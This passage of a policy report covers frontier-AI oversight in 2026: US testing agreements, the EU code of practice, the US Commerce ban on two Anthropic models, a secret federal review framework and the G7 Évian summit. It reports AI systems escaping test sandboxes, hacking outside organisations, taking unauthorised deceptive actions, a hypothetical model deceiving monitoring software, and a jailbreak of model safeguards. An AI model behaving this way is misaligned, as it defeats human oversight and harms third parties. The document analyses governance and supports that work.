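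CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, so testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

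The announcement mentions no power to delay a release and describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary. If CAISI found that Heron could help a novice make a pathogen, it could warn Larkfield and the rest of the government, but Larkfield could release Heron anyway. The section on the American access restriction covers the federal review framework that followed in August 2026.

### Whether rivals can share measurement

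Measurement seems to be the easiest part of a standard for rivals to share, because states can agree on how to grade an answer without handing over a model or promising to stop anything. The network's history gives this some support, since CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to the shared methods even though it has orders to resist foreign regulation. But most members are American allies, the exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks, and none covered biological or chemical weapons. The exercises are therefore stronger evidence that friendly governments can share fairly harmless tests than that rivals can share sensitive ones.

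The main objection is that a good test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. The Canadian institute explains in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share* that such tests may contain detailed answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and that a full account of successful jailbreaks would give attackers instructions. Even harmless questions lose their value if developers train on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* adds that reporting on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. Results can also be strategically sensitive. CAISI's duties include assessing the state of international AI competition, and a government that studies its rivals' models has reason to keep its results private.

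The Canadian institute proposes sharing different amounts with different audiences. The public would learn how testers built and checked a dataset, while trusted governments, including the network's members, could see more. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had already proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Such arrangements could work among allies, but they offer little to China, which is outside the trusted group.

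China and the United States could still agree on a method, run it on their own secret questions and exchange only the scores. But neither could tell whether the other's questions were hard enough. This is a serious weakness, because in the cybersecurity tests the choice of questions affected the scores more than any other factor. The same two models solved more than half of the Intercode puzzles but only about a tenth of those in Cybench.

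## The European Union's code of practice

The testing institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union has made testing a legal duty, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that breaks the rules. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, states the duties in general terms. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a procedure that companies can follow to meet them.

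### From the Act to the code

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to meet these duties. The code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover all general-purpose models.

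Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Participants commented on successive drafts. They had until 30 March 2025 to answer a survey on the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies could therefore argue for changes, but the experts decided what to write.

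The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text with a statement from the experts who led its drafting. They call it the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

### Which models the threshold catches

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or add tests of capability.

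Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 showed the opposite problem, since most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, fell below California's threshold. The EU's threshold probably covers several of them, judging by Anthropic's concession that a 10²⁵ threshold might cover more of its own models than of its rivals'. The table compares the Claude models with Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that the testing institutes used in their first joint exercise, and with the hypothetical Heron.

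| Model | Training operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California's threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Caught | Caught |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Caught if above 10²⁵ | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Caught | Missed |
| Heron's equal, trained with a third of the compute | 4 × 10²⁵ | Caught | Missed |
| Heron's equal, trained with a thirtieth of the compute | 4 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Missed |

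Llama 3.1 is now far behind the frontier, but training it may have taken as much compute as training some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier. If so, no compute threshold can cover those Claude models without also covering Llama 3.1. The last two rows show how better training methods can put equally capable models outside California's rules first and the EU's later. On this evidence, the EU's threshold is the better one for 2026, although it covers some unremarkable models. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold will become more important as training methods improve, but it can only designate a model if it knows how capable the model is.

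### What a signatory has to do

Suppose Larkfield, Heron's developer, signs the code and wants to sell Heron in Europe. It must complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model qualifies, and at least two weeks before release. The framework divides the main risks into measurable tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company will have a model that reaches a higher tier than its current models do. Larkfield sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

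Larkfield then assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. Larkfield also has to look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health. Its tests must draw out Heron's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Tests that use only basic instructions can understate what a model can do, as the institutes' first joint exercise showed.

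Larkfield may continue to develop, sell or use Heron only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for test errors and later improvements to the model. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall Heron as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Like the Seoul promise, this rule applies even when a company's rivals are careless. Larkfield still sets its own tiers, and another signatory could set looser ones, but both would have to justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

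The code also limits comparisons with other models. A signatory can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if its model is no riskier than a reference model that has already gone through the process or that was on the market before the code appeared. The signatory must know the reference model in depth, and if another company made it, the signatory must also have its parameters. Larkfield therefore couldn't use a rival's closed model to skip these steps for an unfiltered Heron, though it might be able to use an open-weight one.

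Under the code, Larkfield must also test whether Heron's filters withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. If they don't, Larkfield could use safeguards the code gives as examples, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or giving access only to vetted users.

Independent outside evaluators must test Heron too. Larkfield must give them enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It must also give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Larkfield can proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could become a loophole if companies define "qualified" narrowly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of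 General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop that the AI Office held on the question.

After release, Larkfield must give some independent evaluators free access to Heron. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publishing their findings for more than 30 business days.

The security requirements are meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Larkfield must at least defend against insiders and a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has to plan for state hackers only if it expects them. Insiders include AI models, so the measures include sandboxes, isolated environments intended to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A model is exempt if a more capable open-weight model exists, presumably because a thief could download that one instead.

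Larkfield should send the AI Office a report by the time Heron goes on sale, with its reasons for going ahead, the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers Larkfield to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim one. Larkfield can redact only what national security laws require, which could allow an American developer to keep the results of classified government tests from the AI Office. Larkfield publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

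The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

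A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's law is stricter in one respect, because it requires Larkfield to report Heron's deception of the monitoring software. The deception seems to fit none of the European code's four categories, because it has not yet caused harm. It might count as a near miss, which can require Larkfield to update its report on Heron "within a reasonable amount of time".

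### Who signed

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic has also signed. *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (Outlook Business, 2025) reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company argued that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

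Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The large Chinese developers are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. The Act still applies to any models they place on the European market.

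### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026 for new models, and must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

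The maximum fine for Larkfield, at 3 percent of its $2 billion revenue, would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to respond. It can also evaluate a model itself or demand specific changes before fining a company for breaking the Act's other rules.

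The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

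Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code may help the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and it covers development before release, including the use of sandboxes. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. If the exemption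 applies, the EU's powers would be weakest during development, when a developer knows least about what its model might do.

The AI Office also has few staff for the work. In July 2026 it had 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code's drafters had recommended 100 in the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results.

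### The dispute with Washington

The American government objects that European rules hold back innovation and give foreign officials power over American companies. Vice President JD Vance made both arguments at the Paris summit in February 2025. That April, while the experts were still drafting the code, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against it. In June, CAISI received its orders to resist foreign regulation.

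President Trump has since threatened to retaliate over Europe's digital rules more generally. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, but the threat could also make the Commission hesitate to use the AI Act against OpenAI or Anthropic.

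The objection has some force. The leading frontier developers are all American, so rules for the most advanced models fall mostly on American companies, and the EU has few frontier developers of its own to lose. But those companies choose to sell in Europe, and most have signed the code. Meta has made the strongest complaint of any company, that the code goes beyond the Act. This is a dispute about how to read European law more than about whether Europe may regulate American models.

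The Commission replies that it treats all providers alike. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters. Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers around the world, and a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with them.

Virkkunen also argues that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur. The Commission is therefore seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission hopes that agreement will be easier now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has offered to cooperate in connection with the G7 summit at Évian,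 as a later section describes.

### Whether developers apply the code outside Europe

Some of the code's requirements are hard to confine to Europe. If Larkfield tests Heron for the European market, it has the results wherever it sells the model. It also can't protect the model's parameters from theft only in Europe. But it could still offer Europeans a version with stronger filters, or release the model there later.

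The code has influenced how people outside Europe describe good practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the European chapter and to a lesser extent on California's SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the code's rule on outside evaluation as a standard for assessing eight American and Chinese developers. Neither document shows that a developer changed its behaviour because of the code.

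Similarities between the code and companies' policies are weak evidence that the code influenced those policies, because companies were already following some of its measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with existing industry practice in the month the code appeared.

A worldwide policy that changed to match the code would be better evidence, but the record is discouraging. In late 2025, months after most of the large American developers had signed, SaferAI reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and found no promise in any of them to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause development unilaterally, although the code it had signed allows a company to continue development only if the risks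 are acceptable. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic judges its risks acceptable, and a company may also promise the AI Office more than it publishes. But the public policies give customers outside Europe little reason to assume that they receive all the code's protections.

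## The United States' restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In a June 2026 letter, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Within hours, the company shut both down for everyone. The ban lasted 18 days and covered British and Canadian users as well as Chinese and Russian ones. The European Commission, by contrast, can have a model withdrawn from sale only under a published law.

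### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model but held it back from wide release because its hacking abilities were so strong. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, identifies this announcement as the trigger for the executive order.

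President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will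 get the model early.

The 30 days end with the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. American officials can therefore see a covered model before any ally does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". The order leaves open whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

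### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to try to break Fable's safeguards. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government then approved the release.

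At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

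The shutdown affected all users, but some reports say it affected only foreigners, probably because the order was narrower than the company's response. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the order covered foreign nationals, but the company removed both models "for all users" and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that American customers lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

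### The security concern

Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials had reason to take any such report seriously, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. A method that completely defeated Fable's safeguards would have given the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities.

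Anthropic disputed this description of the method. It said the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the ban denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

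The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a large commercial interest in the result. But the government has published no evidence that the method was more dangerous. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this method.

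The underlying model can still be harmful. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with key safeguards switched off and internet access enabled. The model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. These tests support the view that Fable's safeguards matter a great deal, but they provide little evidence about whether Amazon's researchers had defeated them.

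Anthropic also objected to the way the government had acted. It argued that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The company does want officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

A senior White House official gave Politico a different account, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked when officials had first raised the concern, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

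### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. But a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented, as a former government lawyer explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

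The letter gave two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

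Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a Canadian employee in San Francisco the technical plans for a controlled device, it would be exporting them to Canada. A Fable user, however, receives only answers to questions, while the model stays on a server.

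In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers whether a model's individual answers could count as controlled exports, but concludes that the letter targeted the models themselves. Analysis in Lawfare was more favourable to the government, describing export law as at least a plausible basis for the restriction on its face.

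The department also acted without consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that an interagency review was unnecessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The four members of Congress had pointed to a provision that seems to require such a review and public notice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the suit was pending when the government withdrew the controls on 30 June.

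Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a free-market critique of the order, no American company had received that label before. The dispute makes the suspicion understandable, but it doesn't prove that Commerce acted for political reasons. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

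### How access returned

The government restored access in stages. The table combines the dates in Anthropic's statements with those in Mayer Brown's account.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General release | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | General release | Approved American organisations at first; talks on other partners |

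On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an American power company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence, but a power company in France could not.

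Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Britain's institute, at least, was testing Mythos 5 in July. In September, Anthropic likewise released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

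Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each one on four questions:

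- How far does it take the user beyond what other tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first question, because eight other models could do the same thing. It might score higher on the third, since the prompts were apparently simple. A shared scale would have let Anthropic and the Commerce Department argue about particular scores, though it would not have forced them to agree.

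### The August framework

The government was reviewing models before the framework was ready. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and gave officials the partners' names. By 8 July it had clearance for a broad release. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Google also gave officials a new cybersecurity model before releasing it in July.

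On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that those present agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the text. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling". The companies had to rely on memory because officials did not let them copy or photograph the document.

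Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Open-weight models are exempt.

The framework's test is classified and its definition is vague, so Larkfield, Heron's hypothetical developer, could not tell from its training plans whether the model was covered and would have to ask. If the NSA's director decided that it was, Larkfield could hand over a nearly finished version for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies would examine it in a secure environment that logs every user. "Employees" would have limited access during the review, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, Larkfield would have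 to restrict its own use of Heron as well as delay its release.

Larkfield and the government would then choose the trusted partners. Both the list of partners and the criteria for joining it are secret. A place on the list could be valuable because a bank with early access, for example, could find and repair weaknesses in its software before criminals had a comparable model. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use the list to favour political allies. This danger is hypothetical, but outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect.

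Larkfield could also decline to take part, since the framework is voluntary and there is no known penalty for refusing. But the Commerce Department could send Larkfield the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, which is why critics on the left and right call the system de facto licensing. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the ban, which is consistent with their argument, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that a close relationship with the government can bring a company lucrative contracts.

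Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors helped shape rules that the smaller companies cannot read. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies outside the meeting had to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Open-weight developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

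The exemption could also help those developers, because they can release models without a 30-day wait. But it leaves a large gap in security, because the framework doesn't cover the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition called in September for the review framework to be published. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework's final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, despite the recent Hugging Face hack. A White House official replied that work with industry to put the framework into practice was continuing.

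The Atlantic Council had already proposed a more open process in July. CAISI would assess models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. That time limit would have made no difference to Anthropic, whose ban ended sooner, but the company could have challenged the written finding. The Atlantic Council also recognised that, under any testing scheme, companies may stop sharing results if those results can lead to a ban.

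### What the ban meant for allies

The ban showed allied governments and companies that the United States could cut off a frontier model overnight without giving them a reason or a way to appeal. British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else, even though British testers had helped examine its safeguards before its release.

The best security argument for such a broad ban is that access is easy to pass on. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in Germany or set up a company in Canada. Since Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, an exemption for allied citizens would have been hard to enforce that evening. This argument is reasonably strong for Fable 5, which anyone could use, but weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners individually and the government could have exempted the allied ones by name. When the government made a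 list two weeks later, it approved American organisations first.

RUSI argues that such restrictions will lead other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Its examples include a group of British firms planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, and Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei is also marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that American limits could lead foreign customers to buy from Chinese companies instead.

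These examples show that countries want alternatives, but not that the ban caused them to switch. Some of the projects are older than the ban. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that RUSI also mentions, dates from February. RANE's warning is a forecast. Figures on foreign customers before and after 12 June would be better evidence, but RUSI notes that data on the companies' customers worldwide is not public.

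The ban also gave customers only limited reason to leave Anthropic. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Moving to OpenAI or Google would not have protected a foreign customer, because the US government could restrict their models too. A downloaded open-weight model would offer protection, but even the best ones are less capable than the leading American models. A cautious company might therefore keep using Fable for difficult work and hold an open-weight model in reserve. The company would then depend less on the United States, and Anthropic would lose few sales at first.

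The August framework did little to reassure allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, and that the EU declined to comment. The text was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose the kind of pre-release access it had to Fable 5.

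## The G7 summit at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France, President Trump had lunch with allied leaders and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Five days earlier, the United States had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. For more than two hours, the guests discussed common standards for frontier models and how allies could regain access to American ones. The leaders signed no agreement on either. Their host, President Emmanuel Macron, announced a platform on which democracies would define standards, but by December the G7 had got no further than considering a new coordinating group.

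### Who was at the lunch

Kirton (2026) notes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 leaders had met company heads in a formal summit session only once before, when President Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville in 2011. The guests at Évian included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run the three leading frontier developers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also represented American companies. Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) lists six more executives, from Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Synthesia (Britain), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India). Axios' *New global order* also lists the head of an Italian lab.

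*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members want their own AI industries and see dependence on the United States as a liability. But few of their companies could replace the three American ones. Synthesia makes videos and Black Forest Labs makes images, so neither would help a bank that had lost access to Mythos 5.

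Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, said that nobody addressed the ban "head-on" and that the group approached it through the interdependence of supply chains, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. Altman met separately with many of the leaders and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners, Axios reports.

### What each side wanted

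European leaders wanted access to the models restored. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected and they use each other's technology. She could offer customers in return, since the EU is becoming a leading market for industrial AI. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and did not complain about the ban, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that the technology should be available to all countries and that he hoped for intensive coordination with Washington, The National reports. Macron asked specifically for wider access to Mythos so that Europeans could use it to defend energy, water and health networks.

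Europe was in a weak position if the talks failed. The Commission had recently announced plans for large computing centres, but critics told Reuters that Europe was years behind. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* adds that the new centres would still need advanced chips, most likely from American companies such as Nvidia. Europe could credibly threaten to buy less from America in the 2030s, but it had little leverage that summer.

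The American delegation controlled what the other delegations wanted and said little in public about its terms. Trump called the lunch "a great meeting on AI" and said that talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Two people in the room told Politico that his remarks also covered the ceasefire with Iran and an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT. The government's actions show its aims more clearly. It had just claimed the power to decide who could use a model, and in May it had shown that it would hold back a G7 text it disliked. AI's energy impact was a sticking point with the United States at the digital ministers' meeting that month, and the final declaration covered only energy consumption, according to an AFP report carried by CP24 (2026).

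The American executives wanted foreign customers and rules they could accept. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should act together against authoritarian governments. He and Hassabis also reportedly favoured easier access for allies and tighter export controls on China. Their security argument appears to have been sincere, but these policies would also have reopened Anthropic's foreign market and hindered its Chinese competitors. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The companies could offer their models and their knowledge of how to test them, which governments could not easily get elsewhere.

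### A coalition or a forum

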